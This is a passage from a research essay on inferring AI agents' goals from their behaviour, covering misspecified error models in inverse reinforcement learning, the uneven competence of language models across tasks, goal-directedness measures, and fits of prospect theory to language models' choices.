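The observer multiplies every difference in value by β/β′, which is positive, so he never reverses a preference. At the junction described earlier, an agent with a β of 2 turned toward its goal 88 per cent of the time because doing so was worth 1 more than turning away. An observer who assumed a β of 0.5 would conclude that it was worth 4 more. The order of preferences also stays the same in longer tasks, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies the value of every plan by that constant.

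The observer still gets the strength of the preferences wrong, which matters if he has to weigh them against someone else's. The argument also holds only if beta is the same in every situation the agent faces.

Skalse and Abate proved that, under the strict standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong beta, and the related model that rewards varied choices tolerates only a wrong weight on variety. The model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no mistakes, even under the loose standard.

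The Boltzmann model does much better by the loose standard. An observer who assumes the model will recover the best policies from any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. Suppose three buttons are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a network, which presses them 70, 10 and 20 per cent of the time. The observer will correctly identify the best button but rank the worthless one second, an error that matters only if someone removes the best button.

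If a language model usually does what is best for its goal, an observer can infer its main goal even with a wrong model of its errors. The inference fails when the network's most common action is a mistake, as when KataGo plays into a ring trap or a vision model gives the same wrong direction for almost every symbol on an eye chart.

### Discounting and false beliefs

Most models of planning include a discount factor, which multiplies the value of a reward for each step the agent has to wait. At 0.99, a reward of 100 that comes one step later is worth 99. Economists' estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely, and nobody has a good estimate for language models. A coding agent that delivers a quick patch instead of a thorough repair may not care about thoroughness, or it may care but discount later results heavily.

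Even a slightly wrong discount factor can badly distort the inferred reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. This holds in every environment where the agent's actions make a difference, and for all three standard error models.

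A small error in the assumed discount factor can make a wrong reward function appear to fit an agent's behaviour. In a simple example, an agent can go straight to its destination and receive 1, or take a two-step detour and receive nothing. It goes straight. Its discount factor is 0.99, but an observer assumes 0.98. The observer considers a different reward function, which gives −196 for the first step of the detour and 200 for the second. He calculates that the detour is still worth nothing, since 0.98 × 200 − 196 = 0, so this reward function seems to fit the behaviour as well as the true one. But under this function, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would value the detour at 2, more than the 1 it gets for going straight, and would take it.

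Skalse and Abate proved that the same problem arises when the observer is wrong about the transition function the agent plans with, which gives the probability of each result of each action. Even if the observer is wrong about only one action, he cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

They illustrate this with an agent on a grid. The agent believes the floor is slippery, so that trying to go right is equally likely to move it straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose it gets a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal move. It expects an average reward of 1, so it keeps trying to go right. If the floor isn't slippery, it moves straight right every time and gets −1. An observer who assumes the agent knows the floor isn't slippery will conclude that it likes moving straight right.

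A hallucinating network can be in the same position. Suppose an AI agent deletes a folder because it falsely believes a backup exists. An observer who assumes the agent knew there was no backup will infer that it wanted to destroy the files. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment may have been in this position too. The map recovered from its internal activity was less reliable about walls, so the model may have had false beliefs about where some moves would lead.

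A more accurate model of the agent's slips would not solve this problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to every error model in which choices depend on the reward function only through the values of actions under optimal planning. If the observer calculates those values from the wrong beliefs, he cannot guarantee even the loose standard, whether he uses a softmax or any other rule to turn them into choices.

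They also showed that a correct error model is not always enough. If an observer infers a network's reward function in a test environment and then uses it where actions have different effects, the result may be completely wrong, because reward functions that fit the original behaviour can rank policies in nearly opposite ways in the new environment. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer an agent's goals in a sandbox and rely on that inference after release.

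All these proofs concern the worst case, and the counterexamples can require unusual rewards. In the detour example, rewards of about 200 had to cancel almost exactly to hide a preference worth 1. With a discount error of 0.001 instead of 0.01, they would have to be ten times larger. Small errors about beliefs also need large differences in reward to have much effect. If the observer is wrong by one percentage point about which of two results will follow an action, the agent must value those results 200 points apart for the action's expected value to be off by 2. An observer with good reason to think such rewards are unlikely can mostly ignore these cases.

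Skalse and Abate accept that their negative results may not hold if the observer can rule out enough reward functions in advance. If the observer knows that the agent gets a reward for only one particular step, such as entering a goal square, a wrong discount factor need not affect the inferred best policies. But the observer must then already know a good deal about the goal. Such knowledge also doesn't help much with the deleted folder, where the false belief is large and ordinary preferences are enough to mislead the observer.

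### Small changes in behaviour

An observer can only estimate a network's choice probabilities from a sample, and his error model will be slightly wrong in ways he can't list. Skalse and Abate therefore asked whether an error model could tolerate any small change in behaviour. For the Boltzmann model and a related model that favours varied behaviour, they proved that, however small the change allowed, it can lead the observer to infer a reward function that ranks policies in almost the opposite order than the true one does.

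Nearly indifferent agents with opposite preferences behave almost identically. With a beta of 2, an agent that values the left button 0.001 more than the right presses left 50.05 per cent of the time, and one that values the right button 0.001 more presses left 49.95 per cent. An observer would need about four million presses to tell either rate reliably from an even split, and a slight effect of the prompt's format could easily be larger than the difference.

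Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because the rewards for pressing each button could all be large but nearly equal. An observer who uses the optimality model may rank the suboptimal policies wrongly even when the agent is optimal, because two reward functions can share a best policy but rank the others differently.

If an agent is nearly indifferent, inferring the opposite of its preference does little harm. The distance measure doesn't reflect this because it rescales every reward function to the same size, so reversing a preference worth 0.001 counts as much as reversing one worth 1,000. But near-even choices don't prove indifference, because a network with strong preferences and a very low beta would also choose almost evenly, and a mistake about its preferences could be serious.

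### When a small mistake does limited harm

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it also begins with a negative result. When actions can vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel, it is possible to construct, for any set of recorded actions, an agent whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed model's but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The agent's probabilities are changed only at the exact actions recorded, so it might favour an angle of 12.31 degrees but not 12.30, which few real agents are likely to do.

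They then proved a bound for better-behaved agents. Let θ* be the number or numbers that describe the agent's true reward, and θ̃ the observer's estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

The right-hand side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the agent visits. This divergence measures how badly the assumed choice probabilities, π̃, predict the agent's real ones, π*. Halving the average divergence halves the bound on the observer's expected squared error.

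The bound requires strong log-concavity, and the constant c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, this condition means that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises must not become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition. They also assume that only one reward fits the agent's behaviour.

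For false beliefs, they proved that the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the transition probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 800. A belief error of 0.01 could then produce a divergence of up to 8. A divergence of 8 would mean that the agent's actions were typically about 3,000 times more probable than the observer assumed. The real divergence may be far smaller, but the guarantee is weak unless the observer knows the agent's beliefs almost exactly.

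Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds, and that ordinary distance is a poor way to compare rewards. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close by that measure, but agents pursuing them would have opposite goals.

These objections limit the hopeful result but don't contradict it, because the two sets of proofs apply to different kinds of question. An observer who wants to know which landing pad a pilot is aiming for has to estimate only one number, and a slightly wrong error model may do little harm. If he wants to infer a language model's goals in general, he can't assume that only a few simple goals are possible, so the negative results are more relevant.

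### Tests with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested their conclusion in three small grid worlds. Each agent could settle for a waypoint worth 1 or risk falling into lava on the way to a more valuable goal, and 30 per cent of its moves went in a direction it hadn't chosen. Some simulated agents underestimated this risk and others cared too much about immediate rewards. The observer estimated the value of the goal on the assumption that the agents were noisy but had neither bias. The error in its estimate grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the real and assumed behaviour.

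The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. In one version, the simulated pilots misjudged how much a burst of power would accelerate the craft, and in another they had not finished learning to fly. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained one program to imitate all 10 and gradually changed the observer's model from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model more closely matched the human pilots.

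*Human irrationality* found much greater harm from a wrong error model. It simulated agents in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and 64 possible reward settings. An observer who mistook a biased agent for a Boltzmann-rational one could do worse than an observer who ignored the agent's behaviour and kept the initial probabilities.

Suppose a short-sighted agent heads for a small nearby reward because a large one is too far away for it to take into account. A Boltzmann observer assumes that the agent considered both, and so concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other. Someone who treated a language model's limited planning as noise could likewise conclude that the model valued whatever was easiest to reach.

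The observer often inferred the goal much better than with the Boltzmann model when it knew the type of bias but not its strength. Short-sightedness can be modeled as ignoring everything beyond a few steps or as discounting later rewards heavily, and the observer still did better than with the Boltzmann model when it mistook one for the other. So a roughly correct account of short-sightedness was useful when only 64 reward settings were possible, although in theory a slightly wrong discount factor can make inference fail.

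Biases other than the overoptimism described earlier also helped reveal the agent's goal. When the observer knew the bias exactly, every type except a simplified version of prospect theory had at least one strength at which he learned more about the goal than he would have from optimal behaviour. This comparison favours bias because it uses the best strength for each type, chosen after the results were known.

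In a driving simulation, a driver had to merge between two cars, and an observer tried to work out which of four reward settings the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer typically gave the true setting a probability of 25 per cent, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the probability rose to 50 per cent. With five steps it was 44 per cent.

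Noise can be informative for a similar reason. An optimal agent always presses the better of two buttons, whether it prefers that button slightly or strongly. A Boltzmann-rational agent presses it more often when the preference is stronger, so an observer who knows beta can work out the strength from the frequency. Observers can measure such frequencies well by rerunning a network many times, but they can infer the strength of its preferences only if they know how the network errs.

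### Networks with known goals

The Lunar Lander experiment comes closest to testing goal inference on neural networks. Hong and colleagues trained the simulated pilots by reinforcement learning, using a deep-learning method for the near-optimal one. They knew which pad each pilot was trying to reach. The half-trained pilots are especially relevant because their mistakes came from incomplete learning. But Hong and colleagues chose the biases to imitate people, and a pilot trained on a single video game may err very differently from a language model.

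The study of polite speech described earlier did use language models with known goals, but it did not compare rival error models.

A more decisive experiment would train networks to pursue many different known goals and ask observers to infer each goal from behaviour alone. The observers would see the same actions and start with the same list of possible goals, but each would use a different error model. These models should include Boltzmann noise, models of human bias, a limited planning budget and a model fitted to the same network's errors on other tasks. The experimenters would also need to check that each network had learned the intended goal, by testing it in situations where that goal and its likely substitutes would lead to different actions.

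Researchers could score each error model by the probability it assigns to the true goal. With ten equally likely goals, a model that typically assigned the true one less than 10 per cent would be worse than guessing at random. If all the error models scored about equally well, the choice between them would hardly matter for those networks and goals. If the model fitted to the network's own errors scored much better than the models of human error, the human models' poor fit would matter a great deal. The tasks would have to include some on which the networks fail in the same way every time, because the Boltzmann model can account for many kinds of occasional error.

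## Whether one rationality parameter can describe uneven competence

An observer who assumes the wrong beta still gets the order of an agent's preferences right, provided the agent has the same beta on every task. That condition may not hold for neural networks. A language model can write excellent code and still fail at simple spatial puzzles, and it is hard to describe both with one parameter.

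Under Boltzmann rationality, an agent's log odds of choosing the better of two options equal the rationality parameter, beta, multiplied by the difference in the options' values. With a beta of 2, the agent errs 27 per cent of the time when the difference is 0.5, 12 per cent when it is 1 and 1.8 per cent when it is 2. The formula has no term for the kind of task, so the agent should err as often when writing code as when rotating shapes if the difference in value is the same.

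Suppose the right choice is worth 1 unit more to a network than the wrong one, both in coding and in spatial tasks. The network chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time in coding, which gives a rationality parameter, beta, of ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.89. It chooses correctly 55 per cent of the time in spatial tasks, which gives a beta of 0.20. An observer who applies the coding beta to a long series of spatial choices will wrongly conclude that the network cares about a nineteenth as much about spatial tasks as about coding, when it is only less skilled at them.

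A short series can mislead him far more. Suppose the network makes ten spatial choices and gets only 3 right. At 55 per cent accuracy, it will do this badly or worse about one time in ten. The observer compares the network's true goal with a rival goal that reverses all the values, so that the 7 mistakes become correct choices and the 3 correct choices become mistakes. Each choice multiplies the odds between the two goals by exp(β) in one direction or the other, which leaves the rival ahead by

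$$\exp(7\beta - 3\beta) = \exp(4\beta)$$

The observer finds odds of about 5.8 million to 1 in favour of the rival goal with the coding beta, but only 2.2 to 1 with the right beta, which is very weak evidence.

Fitting a single compromise beta to equal numbers of coding and spatial choices doesn't solve the problem. The observer would get a beta of 1.18, which means 76.5 per cent accuracy at both. He would then expect far too many coding errors, and the same ten spatial choices would still give him odds of 112 to 1 for the rival.

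With more data, he would eventually correct his mistake, because this network is right slightly more often than it is wrong. More data would not help with a network that is usually wrong, as some vision models were on the eye charts.

### Failures that follow the task

Researchers often call this kind of competence jagged. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, traces the word to two sources. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later used the phrase "jagged intelligence".

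Economists use dull jobs, called real-effort tasks, to study how hard people work for money. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model tried each task 20 times, working from a picture of the screen a human participant would see.

| Task | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100 |
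| Finding the two numbers in a grid that sum to 10 | 97.6 |
| Decoding digits into letters | 94.1 |
| Completing a number sequence | 90.0 |
| Transcribing distorted text | 77.4 |
| Copying a string of symbols and spaces | 37.0 |
| Counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2 |
| Solving a small Sudoku | 25.0 |

The number of possible wrong answers doesn't explain these differences, although under a softmax a task with more of them should produce more errors. There are 120 possible pairs of numbers and 151 possible counts of zeros. If the models had the same beta and the same stakes in both tasks, and all wrong answers were equally bad, an accuracy of 97.6 per cent on the pairs would imply about 97 per cent on the zeros, but the models scored 27.2 per cent. Some of the Sudoku failures may be due to a length limit, because Belotti and colleagues cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, including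 any reasoning, and counted unfinished ones as wrong.

Belotti and colleagues also varied the stakes by promising 50 cents for each correct answer in some prompts and saying in others that there would be no payment. Accuracy was 68.6 per cent with the promise and 68.1 per cent without it, a difference well within chance. They explain this by saying that a language model has no effort to adjust, since each query sets off a fixed computation. That explanation is too strong for models that write out their reasoning, because they write more on some problems than on others. The models may instead not have valued money they could never receive, and even the neutral prompt asked them to be as accurate as possible. The experiment therefore shows that a promise of payment doesn't reduce errors, but not what would happen if something the model really valued were at stake.

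### Whether people and models find the same things hard

Defenders of the human models can point out that people's competence is uneven too. A good lawyer may be bad at arithmetic, and in Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems, most people correctly predicted what would happen to the coffee, but almost nobody did for the stew. A single beta therefore describes people badly as well. However, observers have a fair idea of what people find hard. If networks found the same things hard, observers could use human error rates to account for a network's weaknesses.

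Word puzzles provide some of the clearest mismatches. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) compared language models with 10,000 human players per puzzle on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the New York Times. Players make as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word must include one particular letter. About 91 per cent of players found "data" when the letters allowed it, but the models missed it 94 per cent of the time. The models also missed "toon", "papa" and "ammo" more than 92 per cent of the time, although at least 88 per cent of players found each one. Yet no model ever included a word with a forbidden letter in its final answer.

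The miss rates combine 39 settings of seven models. Thirty of those settings belong to Qwen models, the best of which found only 23 per cent of all the words, so they would probably have missed most of these words anyway. But the stronger models must usually have missed them too, because a miss rate above 92 per cent means that only about three of the 39 settings found the word, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini account for nine settings. The contrast with human players is also exaggerated because they could use hints and because Tuck and Verma chose these words for their large mismatch.

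Across all the words, the rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for a given model ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. Human error rates would therefore help an observer only a little.

The puzzles also provide a rough test of whether higher stakes reduce errors, because the instructions described words that use all seven letters as especially valuable. GPT-5-mini found 78 per cent of these words and 68 per cent of words overall, which is consistent with such an effect. The largest Qwen model found 16 per cent of them and 23 per cent overall. These words are longer than average, and the models did worse on long words, so for Qwen the difficulty seems to have outweighed the extra value.

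Models' factual knowledge can also be uneven across topics. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open-weight models on French quiz questions at three levels, with four possible answers to each. Average accuracy fell from 60 per cent on beginner questions to 48 per cent on expert ones. They then gave five French speakers the questions on the six topics where the models scored highest and the six where they scored lowest. The models did better than the people on the first six topics. On the other six, the people did better, and their accuracy declined gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing at every level.

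On this evidence, a network's beta could be close to zero for a whole topic, including questions that any fan would find easy. All 30 models correctly answered a question about the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly answered one about what is on the heroine's pin in *The Hunger Games*. However, the flat line partly results from how Mosolova and Seddah chose the topics. If a topic's average is near chance, accuracy can't fall much between its beginner and expert questions. The study also involved only five people, and its models had at most 70 billion parameters, which makes them much weaker than the leading commercial ones.

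A much stronger model took part in the Dutch puzzles of van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*. Each puzzle has three clues to different meanings of one word. The answer to "football coach", "alcoholic drink" and "profession", for example, is *advocaat*, which is a coach's surname, a drink like eggnog and the Dutch for lawyer. Three people attempted each of 200 puzzles and were right 54 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, using as much reasoning as it could, was right 88.8 per cent of the time. Its accuracy depended on how many of the three people had solved the puzzle:

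| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-4.1 accuracy (per cent) | GPT-5.6 Sol accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31.4 | 72.5 |
| One | 47 | 50.0 | 90.4 |
| Two | 53 | 68.6 | 93.4 |
| All three | 57 | 78.9 | 95.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the 43 puzzles that no person solved, so an observer who assumed it had human limits would badly underestimate it. But more than half of its mistakes were on those puzzles, so difficulty for people is a better guide to the model's errors here than it was in the Spelling Bee. People and models both did better when the answer was a common word, which would explain some of the overlap.

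*CogToM* (2026), which tests whether models understand what people think and perceive, reports similarly mixed results. On most tasks, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. But on some tasks where the experts agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, the models averaged between 30 and 80 per cent. On tasks about what someone can perceive, the models scored below 30 per cent.

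These studies suggest that an observer could start from human error rates but would have to expect exceptions, some of them very large. The exceptions matter most for goal attribution because they occur where a person would hardly ever fail, so an observer who relies on human rates will mistake a failure for a choice.

### Whether newer models are less uneven

Newer models fail less often. In the real-effort tasks, Google's Gemini Pro gained 22 percentage points on average between versions 2.5 and 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5 gained 21 points between its first version and GPT-5.4. The remaining weaknesses differ between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at counting zeros and GPT-5.2 was the best at Sudoku, each scoring 85 per cent. Using the best model for each task would give an average of 93.1 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for the best single models.

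Whether the models have become less uneven depends on the scale. In the Dutch puzzles, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 47.5 points higher on the puzzles that all three people solved than on those that nobody solved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out about fifteen months later, the difference was 22.8 points. But beta measures the logarithm of the odds of being right, and on that scale the newer model improved about equally on the easy and the hard puzzles, so the difference hardly changed, from 2.10 to 2.04. An observer who needed two different betas for GPT-4.1 would also need two for GPT-5.6 Sol, about as far apart.

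Gans reaches a similar conclusion from theory. He imagines that a model knows the right answers at scattered points along a line of tasks and has to interpolate between them. At a task x between two known points a and b, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

This error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 units, the average errors are 0.33 and 1.33. Adding a known point at the middle of each gap reduces the gaps to 1 and 4 units and halves both errors, but one is still four times the other. In both cases the long gaps take up 80 per cent of the line, so a user who picks tasks at random lands in one 80 per cent of the time and meets more failures than the average gap would suggest.

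Gans assumes this pattern of knowledge rather than estimating it from real models. Developers might also fill the worst gaps first, as KataGo's developer tried to do with ring positions, which would reduce relative unevenness.

### A measure of goal-directedness with one beta

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built a single beta into the measure that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise. An agent's score is the improvement over random guessing when an observer predicts its choices from a given goal. In simplified notation,

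$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{D}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log\frac{1}{n_D}\right]$$

Here π is how the agent really behaves, and π_β is how a softmax agent with goal U would behave. The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. For each level of success an agent could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, to assume as little as possible about how the agent errs. Because they fix only the overall level of success, they get one beta for all the decisions.

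Their example is a mouse that goes toward a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting softmax agent does the same, and its predictions have an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

For one coding choice and one spatial choice, the network from the earlier example would score 0.60 if each task had its own beta, but it scores 0.30 with the single beta that the measure requires. A network that was right 76.5 per cent of the time at both tasks would also score 0.30, so the measure cannot distinguish a network that is excellent at coding but poor at spatial tasks from one that is mediocre at both.

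The score also depends on which tasks the network is given. With the same goal and skills, the network averages 0.46 per choice if nine choices in ten are about coding, and 0.02 if nine in ten are spatial. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge more generally that two agents with almost identical policies can get very different scores if they end up in different situations.

Their experiments don't test uneven competence, because each agent was equally unreliable in every square of the grid. The grid was small, with a cliff along one edge, and each agent made a random move with a fixed probability, which ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across agents. The score fell as the moves became more random, as it should.

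Other measures don't use a fitted beta. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether an agent's policy looks near-optimal for some reward that is available in only a few situations. Uneven competence is still a problem for this measure, because an agent with one very weak skill might not look near-optimal for its actual goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the problem more directly by judging each model against its own capabilities, as measured on subtasks.

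### A separate beta for each task

An observer could instead keep the softmax and give each task its own beta. In the example, values of 3.89 and 0.20 describe the network exactly. They make a typical series of ten coding and ten spatial choices about 21 times more probable than the compromise value does. Separate betas work well if the observer can estimate them from tasks whose goals he already knows.

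Using several betas works much less well if an observer has to infer both the betas and the goal from the same behaviour. Suppose a coding agent writes good features but often leaves security holes. It may value security highly but be bad at it, or be good at it but hardly care. Its choices depend only on beta multiplied by the difference in value between its options, so a beta of 0.20 with a difference of 1 produces the same errors as a beta of 3.89 with a difference of about 0.05.

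Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, for example, already has this ambiguity. It fits a weight to each feature of the outcome, and MacDermott and colleagues note that its users interpret those weights as the agent's utility function. If the features are success at coding and success at spatial tasks, a low weight on spatial success could equally mean that the agent cares little about spatial tasks or that it is bad at them.

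If the observer lets separate betas take negative values, he may also be unable to tell whether the network pursues a goal or its reverse, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The true goal with a beta of −0.85 predicts the network's 7 spatial mistakes and 3 successes exactly as well as the reversed goal with a beta of 0.85. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues allows negative betas, so an agent that always does the worst thing for a goal scores as high as one that always does the best. They suggest that researchers could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

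Ruling out negative betas also causes a problem. If the network gets all ten spatial choices wrong, the true goal fits best with beta set to zero, which treats every choice as a guess. The reversed goal is then ahead by 1,024 to 1. The network may in fact be pursuing the reversed goal, but a consistent blind spot would produce the same choices, so the observer can't tell which explanation is correct from the choices alone.

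The observer must also decide what counts as one task. Adding numbers and counting zeros both look like arithmetic, but the models were perfect at the first and usually failed at the second. Tasks that are too broad will hide such differences, but if they are so narrow that each problem has its own beta, the observer can fit any behaviour but can't predict the next choice.

An alternative is to give each model a number for its ability and each task a number for its difficulty, and add them to get the log odds of success. Belotti and colleagues used such a formula in their statistical analysis. It needs about 30 numbers for their 23 models and 8 tasks, while a separate beta for each model on each task would require 184. But the formula implies that the same model is best at every task, and their results don't fit that well, since different models led at Sudoku and at counting zeros. With only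 20 attempts per task, some of this difference could be luck.

Researchers could settle much of the question by varying the stakes within each task. They would train or instruct a network to maximise points, check on easy choices that it does so, and then vary the points that the same coding or spatial problem is worth. Under a single beta of 2, raising the difference between right and wrong answers from 1 to 2 points should cut errors from 12 per cent to 1.8 per cent in every task. If errors fell at a different but steady rate in each task, separate betas would be justified. If errors didn't fall at all in the weak tasks, no positive beta would describe them, because a softmax with a positive beta predicts fewer errors at higher stakes.

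To test whether separate betas help with goal attribution, the researchers could add a model with separate betas, fixed in advance, to the error models compared in the experiment with known goals proposed earlier. They couldn't rely on existing proofs that well-designed experiments can reveal an agent's goal. As Arghal and colleagues point out, those proofs assume that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an agent with uneven competence does neither.

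## Whether prospect theory and game-theoretic models fit language models' choices

A rationality parameter describes how often an agent errs. Prospect theory and the behavioural models of game theory also describe the direction of its errors, so they would be much more useful to an observer if they fitted language models. Results from tests of both look contradictory, partly because they bear on two separate questions: whether a theory describes a model's choices at all, and whether the theory's fitted parameters resemble people's and stay the same when the task changes. An observer can use a theory with non-human parameters if he can measure them beforehand, but parameters that change from one task to the next are of little use to him.

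### From a gamble to a choice

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted a standard version of prospect theory to seven language models. It treats amounts of money as gains or losses from zero and gives an amount x the value

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\sigma} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\ell\,(-x)^{\sigma} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here ℓ is the loss-aversion coefficient, which economists usually write as λ, the letter that game theorists use for beta. When σ is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The theory also replaces each probability p with a weight:

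$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

For people, Wang and colleagues use estimates from an experiment in Vietnam: σ = 0.67, ℓ = 2.63 and γ = 0.685. With that γ, a 10 per cent chance counts as 17 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 77 per cent.

One of their choices is between a safer gamble, with an even chance of winning $1 or losing $4, and a riskier one, with an even chance of winning $30 or losing $21. The riskier gamble has an expected gain of $4.50, while the safer one has an expected loss of $1.50. But someone with the human parameters values the $30 gain at 9.77 and the $21 loss at −20.22. Each outcome has a weight of 0.45, so the riskier gamble is worth −4.73. The same calculation gives −2.56 for the safer gamble. A softmax with a beta of 1 then predicts that this person takes the safer gamble 90 per cent of the time. If ℓ were 1 and the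 other parameters stayed the same, the prediction would be 16 per cent.

### Seven models and 35 pairs of gambles

Wang and colleagues gave each model 35 such pairs, 256 times each. In 28 pairs, both gambles offered only gains, and the top prize in the riskier one rose from pair to pair. The point at which a model switches to the riskier gamble helps determine σ and γ. Only the other seven pairs included losses, so the estimates of loss aversion depend mostly on them. Wang and colleagues told the open-weight models to answer without reasoning. They let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but did not allow them to calculate expected values.

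To count as fitting, a theory had to predict choice frequencies within 20 percentage points of the real ones on average and have a McFadden's pseudo-R² of at least 0.10. The pseudo-R² measures how much better the theory predicts choices than a coin toss does, from 0 (no better) to 1 (perfect prediction).

| | σ | Loss-aversion coefficient | γ | Average error (points) | Pseudo-R² | Meets both criteria |
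|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 33.2 | 0.092 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 15.5 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 4.7 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 25.7 | 0.067 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 16.1 | 0.225 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 11.5 | 0.206 | Yes |
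| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 13.4 | 0.225 | Yes |

Prospect theory therefore describes five of the seven models acceptably well by these criteria, but their parameters are mostly unlike people's. The loss-aversion coefficients of 0.01 and 4.00 are probably just the lowest and highest values the fitting program could try. Qwen2.5-7B's γ of 3.65 would make a 50 per cent chance count as 13 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as almost nothing, whereas people give small chances too much weight.

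The criteria are hard to interpret. A model that split its choices 70:30 in every pair could not score above 0.12 on pseudo-R², even if the theory predicted every frequency exactly. A low score may therefore mean only that the model chooses fairly randomly. Randomness can't fully explain why the two models failed, since the theory was also wrong about their choice frequencies by 26 and 33 points. Wang and colleagues report no fit scores for people, so this experiment doesn't show whether people would have passed.

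Their choice rule may also have made the fits worse. It is a softmax with beta fixed at 1, so it has no separate parameter for how consistently a model chooses, and the other parameters have to account for any inconsistency. Inconsistency alone could therefore make a model look more averse to risk than it is. In the worked example without loss aversion, lowering σ from 0.67 to 0.45 raises the share of safer choices from 16 to 33 per cent, partly because it shrinks the difference in value between the gambles.

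### Probabilities in words

Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely". To measure how a model interpreted a phrase, they offered it a choice between a chance of $100 given as a percentage and one described by the phrase, and looked for the percentage at which it chose each equally often. Qwen2.5-32B treated "likely" as 65 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash treated it as 46 per cent.

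Changing the wording shifted the loss-aversion coefficients, sometimes by a lot. Mistral-7B's coefficient was 0.57 with numbers, 0.01 when the phrases described only the safer gamble, and 2.26 when they described only the riskier one. Qwen2.5-32B's ranged from 0.95 to 2.01.

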